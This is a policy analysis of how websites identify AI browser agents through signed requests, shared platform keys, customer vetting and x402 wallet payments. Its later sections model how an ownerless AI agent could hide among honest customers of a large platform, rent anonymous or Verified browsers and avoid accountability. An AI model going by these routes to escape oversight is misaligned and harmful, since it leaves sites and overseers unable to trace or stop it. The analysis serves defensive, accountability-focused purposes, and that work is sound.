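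A website can verify a browser's signature and still block it. Of the four companies that OpenAI names, only Vercel lets the browser in without further settings. On Akamai, the site owner has to create a category, add ChatGPT Agent to it and set the category to "Allow". Cloudflare and HUMAN have their own settings. OpenAI also encourages sites that use HUMAN to let the browser through sign-in and checkout, which suggests that some do not.

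Nobody appears to have published what share of web traffic, or even of agent traffic, is signed, but the available figures suggest that it is small. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that only one of its 30 agents, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. That figure counts products, though, and a few popular products could produce most of the traffic. HUMAN Security's *The CISO’s Guide to AI and Agentic Traffic* puts ChatGPT Agent at about 0.2% of the AI-driven traffic the company observed in 2025. Nearly a third came from ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people's chats, and most of the rest came from crawlers and search bots. The 0.2% figure is a poor guide to late 2026 because ChatGPT Agent existed for only part of 2025 and other platforms have started signing since.

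The default settings of the bot-management companies may matter more than the number of signatures, because many site owners never change them. Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September 2026, for all domains new to its network, Cloudflare would by default block two kinds of bot on pages with advertisements: those that collect text to train AI models, and agents that act for a person, including programs that drive a browser. It would still allow bots that index pages for search, and owners can switch the rule off. Cloudflare reasons that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a human to see the page. A shop's checkout or an airline's booking form often has no advertisements, so the rule probably affects agents reading pages more than agents buying things.

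The rule applies to every agent that Cloudflare recognises, including those with a valid signature and a Verified label. It does not affect agents that pass for human visitors. An honest operator can now lose access by identifying itself, at least on pages with advertisements, which weakens the case for signing. Lee and Becker argue that honesty will earn bots more access over time and that losing trusted status across a fifth of the web is "a deterrent with teeth". That threat deters an operator that has trusted status to lose, which for a hosted browser is the platform.

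## Whose reputation does a recognised session carry?

When a site admits a signed browser, it relies on the platform's reputation, but a customer's agent decides what the browser does. Thousands of customers can therefore share the platform's reputation, and the site often can't tell which of them is visiting.

### Direct operators and intermediaries

Cloudflare calls a bot "direct" when only its operator controls it, so a site owner who allows one is deciding about a single organisation. Allowing an intermediary also means accepting whoever uses it, which Cloudflare calls transitive trust. Cloudflare warns site owners that they may trust the operator "but not necessarily every end user driving it".

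In Lee and Becker's example, a site owner may trust the payments company Stripe without trusting everyone who has connected Stripe's tools to a weekend project. They make the same point about Cloudflare's own developer platform, which runs automations for thousands of operators, from large enterprises to developers the site owner has never heard of.

The intermediary label covers very different services. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* gives OpenAI's product browser the same label as Browserbase. But OpenAI also supplies the model and can train it to refuse harmful requests, whereas Browserbase's customers choose their own. The label shows that somebody other than the operator is directing the agent, but not how much control the operator keeps.

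Cloudflare used to treat the difference between operator and user as a reason to withhold verified status. For that reason, its URL Scanner qualified in 2025, but Browser Rendering, the hosted browser it ran on, did not. Browser Rendering was open about being a bot. According to Lee, it signed its requests, and Cloudflare always gave it a bot score of 1, the most bot-like score on its scale. But only the scanner had a single operator, and its separate signature let sites distinguish it from everything else running on the same browser.

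This case was easy because Cloudflare owned both the scanner and the browser and knew exactly what the scanner was for, but a platform seldom knows its customers that well.

According to Cloudflare's *Glossary*, the company retired its separate "signed agent" category on 1 July 2026, so the Verified label no longer shows who directs a bot. Cloudflare's current hosted browser, Browser Run, is Verified although customers still direct it. But Cloudflare lists Browser Run's crawling function under another identity, so a site can set a different rule for it.

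### Does a signature represent "a trustworthy human"?

When Browserbase announced its partnership with Cloudflare, it made a much stronger claim than Cloudflare does. It wrote that when a site sees an AI with a Browserbase identity, "it represents a trustworthy human, with an agent acting on their behalf". For that to be true of a particular session, Browserbase must know its customer, the customer must know its end user, a human must be directing the agent, and that human must be trustworthy.

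When a site complains about a signed request, Browserbase can usually tell which account started the session, but it may not know who is behind the account. Its documentation page *Agent Auth & Identity* describes an API key as "account-level" identity and leaves customers to manage who holds their keys. In the May 2026 edition, customers also had to request access to signing, which gave Browserbase a chance to look at them first. The page doesn't specify what the company checks, and a site would see the same signature whether Browserbase had examined a customer closely or not at all.

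A signature can show even less about whether the customer knows its end user, because the platform makes the signature and nothing in it comes from the end user. In the restaurant example, Instinct's maker presumably knows the woman as a user of its app. Another customer might resell access to people it knows nothing about, and its requests would look the same to the restaurant. Cloudflare is experimenting with a way for intermediaries to pass on information about the end user, but that would be an addition to the signature.

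The standard doesn't require a human to direct the agent. Meunier and Major define a "user" as an entity that starts requests through an agent, which may be a person or "another system". How the user directs the agent is outside the scope of their draft. A program that no person is supervising can therefore make a browser send signed requests without breaking the protocol.

Browserbase's own documentation also suggests that a signature does not prove there is a human behind an agent. Its four-layer "identity ladder" puts signed agents on one layer and "human-verified" agents on another, which uses a separate proof of personhood. The extra layer would be unnecessary if the signature were already proof.

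No signature could show that the human is trustworthy, since people often commit fraud under their own names. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe trust as built over time and based on reputation. A first-time end user has no reputation yet, and can't easily build one if every session appears under the platform's name.

The signature therefore supports none of the four premises directly. It shows that the request came from Browserbase's systems, which helps with the first premise because Browserbase can then trace the account. Browserbase's *Your agent needs a passport, not a disguise* goes too far in advertising Web Bot Auth as cryptographic proof of who an agent is "and who it represents". The cryptography doesn't include the check that a passport office makes on an applicant before issuing a passport.

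A more charitable reading is that Browserbase was promising to accept only trustworthy customers. Even if that promise was sincere and mostly kept, a site would be relying on Browserbase's customer vetting.

### One key for everyone or one key each

A platform can sign for its customers with a shared key or with customer-specific keys. With a shared key, it uses one private key for everybody, so a company collecting its own invoices and a ticket scalper both appear to the site as the platform. They share a reputation, and each customer benefits or suffers from what the others do. With customer-specific keys, each customer has a separate signature, so a site can allow one and block another.

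To achieve this, each customer needs a separate key directory as well as a separate key. In Meunier and Major's draft, sites identify a visitor by the web address of its key directory, because operators replace their keys from time to time and sites need an identifier that stays the same. If a platform put 10,000 customers' keys in one directory, a site that followed the draft would still treat the customers as one visitor. A site could tell the keys apart, but it would lose track of each customer whenever the platform changed that customer's key.

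Amazon's preview of Web Bot Auth for AgentCore Browser used one signing key for the whole service, according to Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025). AWS intends to give each customer its own keys and key directory once the protocol is final. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (30 October 2025) announced that the service would generate credentials, sign requests and register with bot-management companies for customers, who only have to switch the feature on. AWS's longer announcement, *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth*, says this makes a customer's agent "appear as a verified bot" to sites that admit such bots.

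In AWS's example of what customers would gain, a finance company called FinCo uses agents to fetch documents from its suppliers' websites. A supplier could allow FinCo's agents 100 requests a minute, forbid them to create accounts, and block every other signed agent. With the shared key, the supplier can't set that policy, because FinCo's agents have the same identity as those of every other AgentCore customer who has turned on signing.

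AWS has given no date for the change. In June 2026, its *Reducing CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth* still called the feature a preview and explained that checking the signature confirms that a request comes from AgentCore.

Browserbase appears to use the shared design too. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for Browserbase* lists one key directory, on Browserbase's domain, and according to Browserbase's documentation, site owners can choose to allow "Browserbase sessions". The company doesn't say how many keys are in the directory, but under the draft they would all count as one identity.

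Anchor Browser signs customers' requests with its own key, but two accounts from the company disagree about whether it does so by default. Its *Cloudflare Web Bot Auth* says the platform signs a customer's requests "as Anchor Browser" if the customer turns on an option that is off by default. Anchor's chief executive, Raman, claims in *AWS Just Backed Signed Bot Traffic. Here's How HTTP Message Signatures Work* that every session is already signed. Raman adds that a site can trace a signature to "a named agent operator". Because customers share Anchor's key, that operator is Anchor, regardless of who rented the browser.

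Kernel lets its customers make their own keys and publish them on their own domains. Customers can then register with a company that protects websites, such as Vercel, but Kernel treats this as optional. A customer that signs with its own key has to build its own reputation rather than borrow Kernel's. However, Cloudflare also lists Kernel itself, with a key directory on Kernel's domain, so some of Kernel's traffic may carry Kernel's identity.

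Shared keys let a small business gain recognition on its first day, without asking each bot-management company to review it, and sites can't use the signature to track that business across the web. Lee and Becker concede that transitive trust may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable". Customer-specific keys could force small customers to choose between building a public record and being treated as strangers.

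Sites would also have to find all those keys. Cloudflare has proposed registries, lists of key directories that anyone can publish, and a "card" for each operator's details, such as a name and a contact address. Operators fill in the cards themselves, so an agent could supply unconfirmed details. Cloudflare describes keys as a pseudonymous form of identity and notes that Amazon's planned method does not identify individual users. An ownerless agent that managed to become a customer would therefore get a key like anyone else. But sites could judge that agent on its own record, so it would lose most of the advantage of hiding among better-behaved customers.

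### How much abuse a pool can absorb

Browserbase's *Showing up on the web with agent identity* says that most browser agents aren't trying to sneak past websites' defences. That is plausible, but a dishonest customer benefits from being in a pool of mostly honest ones. The following example uses invented numbers to show how large that benefit can be.

Suppose a platform sends 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 100 (0.01%) are abusive. An ownerless agent then becomes a customer and adds 1,000 sessions a day, all abusive. Now 1,100 of the 1,001,000 daily sessions are abusive, or about 0.11%, roughly eleven times the earlier share.

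Suppose also that a site earns $0.50 from a good session and loses $200 on a bad one, perhaps because of a fraudulent purchase. The site sees the same mix of sessions as the platform as a whole and can't tell the customers apart, so it must admit all of them or none. If *p* is the share of abusive sessions, the site should block the pool when its expected loss exceeds its expected gain:

200 × *p* > 0.50 × (1 − *p*)

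This is true when *p* is above 0.50 ÷ 200.50, or about 0.25%. The pool is still well below that level, so the site keeps admitting everyone, including the newcomer.

| Who the site must admit or block together | Sessions a day | Abusive | Abusive share | Site's average result per session | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original pool | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | gains $0.48 | Admit |
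| The pool with the newcomer | 1,001,000 | 1,100 | 0.11% | gains $0.28 | Admit |
| The pool with three such newcomers | 1,003,000 | 3,100 | 0.31% | loses $0.12 | Block |
| A pool a tenth the size, with one newcomer | 101,000 | 1,010 | 1.0% | loses about $1.50 | Block |
| The newcomer alone, with its own key | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | loses $200 | Block |

The newcomer does $200,000 of damage a day across all the sites, but each site still does better by admitting the pool than by blocking it. Sites would block a platform a tenth as large if it carried the same agent, so an agent looking for cover would do best on the largest and most respectable platform that will accept it.

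Customer-specific keys change the result because the site can judge the newcomer separately from other customers. If the site blocks a customer after five abusive sessions, it loses $1,000 instead of $200,000, and the honest customers keep their access. To continue at the same rate, the agent would need 200 new customer identities a day. The benefit depends on how hard it is to open another account. If opening one is easy, sites will have to distrust every new customer, including the honest ones.

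The result depends on the assumptions. A bank that loses $2,000 on a bad session should block the pool once about 0.025% of its sessions are abusive, so it would stop admitting the platform as soon as the newcomer arrived. The result also changes if the agent concentrates on one site. If that site normally receives 10,000 of the platform's sessions a day and then also gets all 1,000 bad ones, the abusive share there rises to about 9%. The site will block the platform and turn away almost 10,000 good sessions a day.

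Real sites can also do more than admit or block a whole pool. They can let agents read pages but not create accounts, or they can stop a session that starts to look suspicious. Lee and Elmore describe a Cloudflare tool, Precursor, that assesses behaviour throughout a session and was running on 73,438 domains when they wrote. Tools like this could remove some bad sessions without blocking the whole pool, though they would work less well against an agent whose clicks looked just like those of an honest customer's agent.

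Cloudflare can withdraw Verified status from a platform's service if it breaks the rules and, after repeated violations, from every bot the organisation runs. In the example, withdrawal would cut off nearly a million good sessions a day to stop 1,100 bad ones. The platform therefore has a strong reason to look for the newcomer, but Cloudflare also has a reason to hesitate before withdrawing the status.

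The most important assumption is that the ownerless agent behaves badly on the sites it visits. If it only reads pages, opens accounts and pays its bills, it doesn't add to the share of abusive traffic. A record of past conduct, whether the platform's or one customer's, doesn't show whether anyone is responsible for the agent.

### The comparison with bulk email

Bulk email providers, which send newsletters and receipts for other businesses, have long had a similar problem. Many of their customers share network addresses. Mailbox services track how much spam comes from each address, so if one customer sends a lot of it, messages from others using that address may also end up in spam folders. A large sender can pay for its own address and then depends mainly on its own record, much as a platform's customer would with its own key.

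Email providers have reason to watch their customers, because one bad sender can quickly drive away the good ones. They commonly suspend accounts that attract complaints and limit how much new customers can send. Pooled reputation can therefore work when the company running the pool stands to lose business and can identify the offender. Hosted-browser platforms are in a similar position.

The comparison with email fails in several ways, though, most of which make browsers harder to police. An email sent from a shared network address usually still names the customer's own domain, and the customer can sign the message for that domain. A mailbox service can therefore hold a bad sender responsible without blocking the whole address, but a website that receives a request signed with a shared key can identify only the platform. A mailbox service can also scan complete messages before delivery and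 set aside suspicious ones, whereas a browser session happens one step at a time. A shop may not learn that a purchase was fraudulent until weeks later.

Email also handles complaints better. When people press the "report spam" button, some large mailbox services pass the complaint to the provider that sent the message, which can trace it to a customer. Web Bot Auth has no equivalent, and Meunier and Major's draft doesn't define a way for sites to share their assessments of an agent. A company like Cloudflare can partly fill the gap because it sees traffic to so many sites, but only for the sites it protects.

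Finally, spam is usually profitable only in large quantities, which are easy to notice. An ownerless agent might need only a few sessions to open an account with a cloud provider and order a server. Ten abusive sessions would raise the share in the example from 0.01% to 0.011%, which no site would notice in the pool's record.

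## What do the platforms check before they rent out a browser?

A website that judges a platform by its overall record won't notice ten bad sessions among a million good ones. The platform is more likely to notice them because it can link each session to an account. Much therefore depends on who can open an account. Companies call their checks on new customers "vetting" or KYC ("know your customer"), but these terms can mean anything from a confirmation email to showing a passport on a video call.

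### Five kinds of check

The simplest check is whether the customer has a working email address or a login from another service, such as Google. This shows that the customer controls that account and gives the platform somewhere to send a warning, but it doesn't show that a person opened the account.

Customers usually pay by card, and the card's bank has probably identified the cardholder. But the platform may learn little more than that the payment went through, and the cardholder may not be the person running the agent. Browserbase accepts payment from a cryptocurrency wallet without an account, which removes even the link to a bank.

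To check legal identity, a platform compares a passport or company registration document with an official record or a live face. This is the only check that directly tests whether a person or organisation has to answer for the agent, which an ownerless agent lacks. It can still fail if the documents are forged or if somebody lets the agent use their identity.

In a review of intended use, the platform asks which sites the customer plans to visit and why. This is worth asking separately from who the customer is, because an identified company can still have harmful plans. But the answer is self-reported, so the platform can't rely on it without monitoring how the customer later uses the browser.

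By monitoring customers after admission, a platform can check their activity against what they declared or against its own rules. This can catch a customer who lied or whose plans changed. It also matters when a person starts an agent and then stops supervising it, because the account could have passed every check on the day it opened. However, monitoring detects bad behaviour, so it would miss an ownerless agent that behaves well.

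The law requires banks to identify their customers. Platforms seem mostly to decide for themselves how many of these checks to run, though governments have considered requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

### Opening an account at Browserbase

Browserbase's *Terms of Use* (2025) let customers log in through Google or GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Customers' privacy settings on those sites determine how much Browserbase learns about them. Customers promise that any contact details Browserbase requests are accurate. They also declare either that they are old enough to make a contract (or have a parent's permission) or that they have authority to sign for an organisation. An ownerless agent could not truthfully make either declaration, but Browserbase doesn't describe any step that would detect a false one.

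According to Browserbase's *Pick a plan*, the free plan needs no credit card. The other plans differ in how much a customer can run and how well the browsers get past bot checks. The limits below come from Browserbase's November 2026 price list (*Browser agent infrastructure that scales with you*) and documentation.

| Plan | Monthly price | How a customer gets it | Browsers at once | Help with getting into websites |
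|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Signs up | 3, for up to 15 minutes each | None |
| Developer | $20 | Chooses it in the account settings | 25 | Proxies and automatic CAPTCHA solving |
| Startup | $99 | Chooses it in the account settings | 100 | The same, with more proxy data |
| Scale | Negotiated | Contacts the sales team | 250 or more | Verified browsers and CAPTCHA solving |

The free plan includes only one browser-hour a month. Customers on the Developer plan and above pay through Stripe and can buy use beyond their monthly allowance. None of these steps involves a documented check of legal identity.

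The Scale plan is the first that requires customers to deal with Browserbase's staff, which tells those who want to upgrade to book a demo or write to its sales team. Browserbase's *A browser with real browser fingerprints* also has a form for requesting access to Verified browsers. Web Bot Auth, which was still in beta in November 2026, has a separate form.

Browserbase at first presented signing as a selective feature. In *Stealth just got a huge upgrade* (2025), the company promised that "select customers" would be able to bypass Cloudflare "in an official capacity", but gave no criteria for choosing them. A day earlier, in the partnership announcement *Cloudflare & Browserbase*, Casper (2025) wrote that signing would let Browserbase "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents. To do that honestly, Browserbase would have to ask what each agent was for, but Casper mentions only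 that customers can apply to the company's identity team.

The sales conversation may provide some of the missing scrutiny. Browserbase says its team helps design a plan around a customer's technical and business needs, which probably requires asking what the customer does. An applicant with no company and nobody to attend the demo might well stand out. But a salesperson's job is to find customers, and Browserbase advertises the Scale plan as a way into difficult websites. It writes, "Encounter a block you can't get past? Verified supports it," and tells the reader to contact sales.

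Browserbase considers some uses sensitive. Under the style guide in the August 2026 edition of its documentation, staff must not create demos or make sales promises about banking, event tickets, streaming, LinkedIn and several other subjects, and the marketing team must review any text that touches on them. This rule restricts only what the company advertises, not which customers it accepts.

Browserbase's documentation also offers customers a ready-made agent for running basic identity checks on other companies. The agent looks a company up in the official register, confirms its registration number and status, and searches American, UN and EU sanctions lists. Browserbase doesn't say whether it runs the same checks on companies that want to rent its browsers.

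### Identity, purpose or willingness to pay

In May 2026, Browserbase's *Agent Auth & Identity* arranged the company's forms of identity in an "identity ladder" with four layers:

| Layer | How it works | What it shows about the customer |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The customer's program sends a secret key to start a browser | Somebody with access to an account sent the request |
| Credential vault | The agent fetches website passwords stored in 1Password | Somebody gave the agent access to those passwords |
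| Signed agent | Browserbase signs the agent's web requests | Browserbase has turned signing on for this account |
| Human-verified | AgentKit, a proof of personhood, links a wallet to a registered human | A human registered the wallet, but not who that human is |

Browserbase's layers are better understood as separate permissions, each based on a different check. The company wrote that each layer builds on the one before, but it offered AgentKit "instead of API keys or KYC", so a customer could reach the top layer without the API key from the bottom one.

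None of them establishes the customer's legal identity, which AgentKit is designed to keep private. None checks the customer's purpose either, unless Browserbase asks about it on a form or in a sales call. Access to a Verified browser seems to depend more on the customer's plan than on security vetting. The clearest published condition is being on the Scale plan. In Browserbase's August 2026 table of plans, Verified access rises from none to "Basic" to full as the plans get more expensive. The November price list shows the same progression but calls the feature "Stealth Mode".

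Web Bot Auth is a partial exception. Browserbase asks customers to request it and doesn't publicly tie it to the Scale plan, so staff are most likely to judge the customer at this step. By November 2026, the documentation no longer included the ladder, but the request form remained.

Requiring payment still has some value as a filter. Negotiating a contract takes time and money, which should discourage people who want to open hundreds of accounts and abandon them. A large customer also has more to lose if Browserbase closes its account. But an agent with its own income could pay, and the payment wouldn't show whether anybody was responsible for the agent.

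### How the other providers compare

The table below compares Browserbase with seven other providers, including Hyperbrowser, another platform. "Not documented" means the sources named in the row describe no such check. "Not looked up" means the comparison doesn't cover the point, so the provider may well run the check.

| Provider | Login and payment | Legal identity | Intended use | Monitoring after admission | How a customer gets signed requests |
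|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browserbase | Google or GitHub login accepted: Browserbase, August 2025. No card for the free plan: Browserbase, December 2026 | Not documented; customer promises accurate details: Browserbase, August 2025 | Not documented; Scale plan requires contact with staff: Browserbase, August 2026 | Records every session for debugging; screening not documented: Browserbase, May 2026 | Requests beta access: Browserbase, November 2026 |
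| Anchor Browser | Not looked up | Not looked up | Not looked up | Not looked up | Turns on a session setting: Anchor Browser, May 2026 |
| Hyperbrowser | Not looked up | Not looked up | Not looked up | Not looked up | Not looked up |
| Kernel | Not looked up | Not looked up | Not looked up | Not looked up | Publishes its own key on its own domain: Kernel, May 2026 |
| Browser Use Cloud | Not looked up | Not looked up | Not looked up | Not looked up | Not looked up |
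| Amazon AgentCore | AWS account: AWS, June 2026. Payment not looked up | Not looked up | Not documented for signing: AWS, June 2026 | Not looked up | Ticks a box when creating the browser: AWS, June 2026 |
| Cloudflare Browser Run | Account number and token: Cloudflare, 2026. Payment not looked up | Not looked up | Not looked up | Not looked up | Cloudflare signs automatically: Lee, August 2025 |
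| OpenAI's product browser | Paid ChatGPT account: OpenAI, 2026 | Not looked up | Not looked up | Not looked up | OpenAI signs automatically: OpenAI, November 2026 |

The providers differ most visibly in how a customer gets signed requests. Browserbase requires customers to ask for signing, while AWS and Anchor Browser let customers turn it on themselves, and neither describes an application process. Customers of those two can therefore use the platform's shared reputation as soon as they have an account that can create browsers, with no further checks between opening the account and presenting a trusted signature to websites.

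AWS can at least connect each browser to an account, though none of the account information reaches the website. To turn on signing, a customer has to assign the browser a role, which is a set of permissions inside the customer's AWS account, and AWS's instructions tie that role to the account number.

Kernel's customers, who sign with their own keys, need to control a domain, which is a modest hurdle.

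Published documents are an imperfect guide to what companies do. A platform may screen new accounts for stolen cards or suspicious networks without disclosing it, because a detailed description would help the people it wants to exclude. But a website deciding whether to trust the platform's signature can't rely much on checks that nobody has described.

Browserbase doesn't say whether it searches its session recordings for abuse. According to its price list, it keeps data for 7 days on the free plan and 30 days or more on paid plans, so the most useful evidence may be gone before a shop discovers a fraudulent purchase.

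### What sellers of residential proxies ask

The companies that sell residential proxies publish much stricter rules. Bright Data, one of these sellers, opens its residential network only to registered companies, and an employee reviews each application. As of November 2026, an applicant needed:

- an email address on the company's own domain, since Gmail and similar accounts don't qualify
- money already in its Bright Data account
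- a company registration document
- a description of the business and what it wants to collect
- a website or some other active presence online

Bright Data may also ask the contact person for a passport or driving licence and for a video call. Staff may look at the company's systems during the call. Bright Data rejects personal projects. Applicants should hear about their status within 48 hours.

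Approval covers only the use that the company described. Bright Data says it monitors the residential network around the clock and blocks requests to types of website outside that use. A firm approved to compare hotel prices, for example, would presumably get an error if it tried to reach a bank's website. On paper, then, Bright Data runs all five checks on these customers, and the checks support each other because staff know who the customer is and what it promised to do, and the network can block other uses.

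Bright Data says it is cautious because residential addresses belong to real people who agreed to share their connections. If a customer commits fraud through one of these addresses, the traffic appears to come from the home of the person who shared the connection. Browserbase documents no comparable check on customers who use its residential proxies.

Bright Data loosened its know-your-customer (KYC) checks in 2024 and 2025, then tightened them in 2026. According to a company page online in April 2024, new customers went through live video identification and a personal review by a compliance officer. Later that year, Proxyway's *Bright Data Introduces Residential Proxy No-KYC Mode* reported that customers could skip KYC if they kept to about 200 approved websites. By December 2025, Bright Data's *Know Your Customer (KYC) FAQs* allowed access to any domain without KYC, as long as the customer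 obeyed the site's robots.txt file. Bright Data still offered shared residential addresses without KYC in May 2026. In July, it made the check compulsory for new residential access and planned to cut off existing customers who hadn't passed by the end of November.

In the looser period, Bright Data replaced part of the identity check with closer monitoring. Proxyway reported that Bright Data required customers who skipped KYC to install its certificate, in order to prevent misuse. Such a certificate can let a proxy company read traffic that would otherwise be encrypted. Browserbase does not need one because it runs the browser and can record the pages directly. Hosted-browser platforms are therefore better placed than proxy sellers to monitor their customers, though they document less of this monitoring.

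Bright Data might have made KYC compulsory again because monitoring alone let too much abuse through, or because of legal or commercial pressure. The company says KYC protects the people behind the addresses, but that was just as true when customers could skip the check, so it doesn't explain the change.

The strict rules also have large gaps. Without KYC, customers can still buy what Bright Data calls ISP proxies, which have fixed addresses registered as residential, and a service that solves CAPTCHAs and handles blocks. Even a company that Bright Data has rejected for the residential network can use these products. Bright Data also rents out a hosted browser. In March 2026, the company's *Browser Infrastructure for AI Agents* offered a trial with no credit card and didn't mention KYC, though this was before the July change.

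Byteful, another proxy seller, doesn't require KYC from every customer, but it may flag an account because of its activity, and the customer must then verify its identity to keep using the service. An outside company verifies the customer using biometrics and human review, usually within minutes. This is cheaper than checking everyone and spares honest customers some trouble, but an agent that avoids attention would never face the check.

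There is little independent evidence of how well these checks work. Bright Data has publicised an audit by the firm Herzog Strategic, which describes video identification, individual approval by a compliance officer, more than 27 indicators for judging applicants, and a staff member who watches each approved account. The audit is useful evidence that these procedures existed, but it reaches the public through the audited company and doesn't show how many abusive customers got through. Proxyway is more independent, but it reported a policy change and didn't test the checks.

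The proxy sellers therefore show that a company in a related business can demand documents and hold customers to the use they declared without losing every customer, but they are not evidence that these checks would keep out a determined impostor.

### The customer's own users

All of these checks apply to the platform's customer, who may be renting browsers for thousands of other people. Browserbase's advertised totals imply an average of roughly 3,500 sessions a month per customer. One approval at the start can cover all of those sessions, whoever directs the browser.

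Browserbase's terms allow businesses to build their own products on the platform and make them responsible for everything that happens through their accounts. A business may not give its users the account password, but it can let them direct browsers through its app. The terms don't require it to find out who those users are. The terms' most specific duty towards the people in a session concerns privacy. A business that records sessions must obtain any necessary consent and show a label for as long as the recording lasts, but it can do both without knowing its users' names.

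Browser Use's data-protection contract also distinguishes the customer from the "Customer's End Users". Its definition of a security incident excludes incidents that either of them causes, so it treats an incident caused by an end user like one caused by the customer.

Browserbase relies on liability to give customers a reason to be careful. If someone makes a claim against Browserbase because of how a customer used the platform, the customer has to cover the losses and legal fees. A business with assets and a reputation would want to know enough about its users to avoid that bill. A customer with a false name has much less to fear, because Browserbase would first have to identify them, and if the customer were an ownerless agent, there would be nobody to pay the bill.

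## Could an agent with no person behind it get a session?

An ownerless agent could rent an ordinary browser from Browserbase without lying about who it is, because Browserbase also sells sessions that require no account, login, contract or sales call. Browserbase's *x402 protocol integration* lists "Anonymous usage" among the purposes of this service and describes it as a way to run browsers without sharing personal information. A browser that websites recognise is harder to get, but Browserbase offers a way to get one without an account too.

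### Paying from a wallet

Browserbase launched the service with the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in December 2025. It uses x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web service in cryptocurrency when it makes a request. The name comes from 402, the "Payment Required" code that a web server can send instead of a page.

The agent's program first requests a browser for a certain number of minutes. Browserbase's server replies with the 402 code, a price and the address to pay. The program signs an authorisation for that amount with the private key of a cryptocurrency wallet, then repeats the request with the authorisation attached. A payment company, acting as what Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* calls the "payment facilitator", checks the authorisation and moves the money. Browserbase then returns an address where the program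 can reach the browser. According to Browserbase's *x402 quickstart*, the program can pay again to extend the session, or end it early and perhaps get a refund.

The money is USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the US dollar. A wallet is little more than a public address and a private key that signs payments, and software can hold a key as easily as a person can. Coinbase's Leffew (2025) promised in *Browserbase Enables Native Agentic Browser Sessions with x402 and USDC* that agents could use the web with "no accounts, API keys, or human setup". Browserbase wrote that agents could start a browser "without human approval or credential management". Both companies probably had in mind an agent whose owner funds the wallet and wants to avoid paperwork, but the server receives the same signed payment if the owner is gone.

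Browserbase was still publishing instructions for buying sessions this way on 1 December 2026. The price is less certain. In June 2026, Browserbase charged one cent for five minutes and 12 cents for an hour, but a sample reply in the company's quickstart shows a charge equivalent to 50 cents for half an hour, probably an earlier price. At the June rate, running one browser all year (8,760 hours) would cost about $1,051.

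That is not much for an agent with any income. The small model that copied itself in Air and colleagues' experiment needs a graphics processor that rents for one or two dollars an hour, so running a browser constantly would add only 6–12% to that cost. Anonymity also costs little, since Cloudflare charges even its paying account holders nine cents for each browser-hour beyond their monthly allowance.

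For this money, the buyer gets a standard browser rather than a Verified one. In the quickstart, the buyer chooses only the number of minutes, and Browserbase mentions no proxies, saved logins or signed requests. A site with bot protection would probably treat this browser like any other automated visitor from a data centre, so the agent would gain little from Browserbase's reputation.

Browserbase can still see these sessions. Leffew's post includes a picture of Browserbase's session history that shows x402 purchases. The company could presumably end a session and refuse further payments from the wallet that paid for it, but this is a weak sanction because creating a new wallet is free.

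Browserbase also advertises that x402 payments carry "no fraud risk", presumably because buyers can't reverse them the way cardholders can reverse card payments. That protects Browserbase's income, but it also removes one warning that something may be wrong with an account, because an x402 payment has no cardholder to dispute the charge.

### Upgrading to a Verified browser

A buyer without an account can get a Verified browser through AgentKit, a toolkit from Tools for Humanity. Tools for Humanity is the company behind World (formerly Worldcoin), an identity network that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. AgentKit supplies a proof of personhood, a credential that shows a unique human registered it but doesn't reveal who.

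The human first goes to an Orb, a device that scans the iris to check that this person has not already registered. The human then uses World's phone app to add a wallet's address to AgentBook, a register on World's blockchain. The human has to do this only once. After that, the agent signs a short message with the wallet's private key each time it asks for a browser. The message includes a random string and expires quickly, so a stolen copy is of little use. Browserbase identifies the wallet from the signature and supplies a Verified browser if the wallet is in AgentBook.

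If the proof is missing or invalid, Browserbase still gives the agent the standard browser it paid for and doesn't return an error.

Account holders generally need the Scale plan to get full access to Verified browsers. Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* offers wallet holders the same kind of browser "without requiring API keys, accounts, or KYC", and the company's price table lists no surcharge for it. An agent that controls a registered wallet could therefore rent this kind of browser, apparently for 12 cents an hour, without negotiating a contract as other customers do.

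Browserbase checks the proof only when the session starts, and the session stays Verified until it ends. The website can identify the browser as a Verified Browserbase browser, but it doesn't receive the proof or any information about the wallet or the person who registered it. A site therefore can't use the proof to set a separate rule for agents that got in through AgentKit, and those agents benefit from the reputation that Browserbase's contract customers have helped build.

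### What the proof establishes

Browserbase claims that AgentKit proves something stronger than an API key does, namely that "a real human is behind this agent". The check shows only that whoever or whatever sent the request could use a wallet's private key, and that a human who had passed an Orb scan had registered that wallet earlier. It doesn't show whether that human is directing the agent or knows it exists.

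Suppose a man registers a wallet in March so that his shopping agent can use better browsers. He gives the agent the private key and $200 in USDC, enough for more than 1,600 browser-hours at the June rate. By June he has forgotten that the agent is running on a rented server. In September it is still opening Verified browsers, each time with a fresh and valid proof. Browserbase would receive the same proof if the man had sold the key, lost it to a thief, or died.

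Tools for Humanity's chief product officer compared registration to giving an agent power of attorney, according to The Paypers. BusinessGhana's *World launches tool to verify humans behind AI shopping agents*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, goes further, saying AgentKit tells websites that a verified human "approves of the agent's purchasing decisions". Neither description fits the September sessions well. A power of attorney normally names the person granting it and specifies what the holder may do, and the grantor can usually withdraw it.

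The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which works on identity standards, uses a list of seven properties that delegation has in the physical world and often lacks online. Two of these are that people can choose to delegate only some of their permissions and can make a particular party responsible for what happens. Browserbase's version of AgentKit seems weak on both. Any registered wallet unlocks the same Verified browser, with no documented limit on which websites it may visit. The person who registered the wallet stays anonymous, so a website with a complaint can't find them through the proof.

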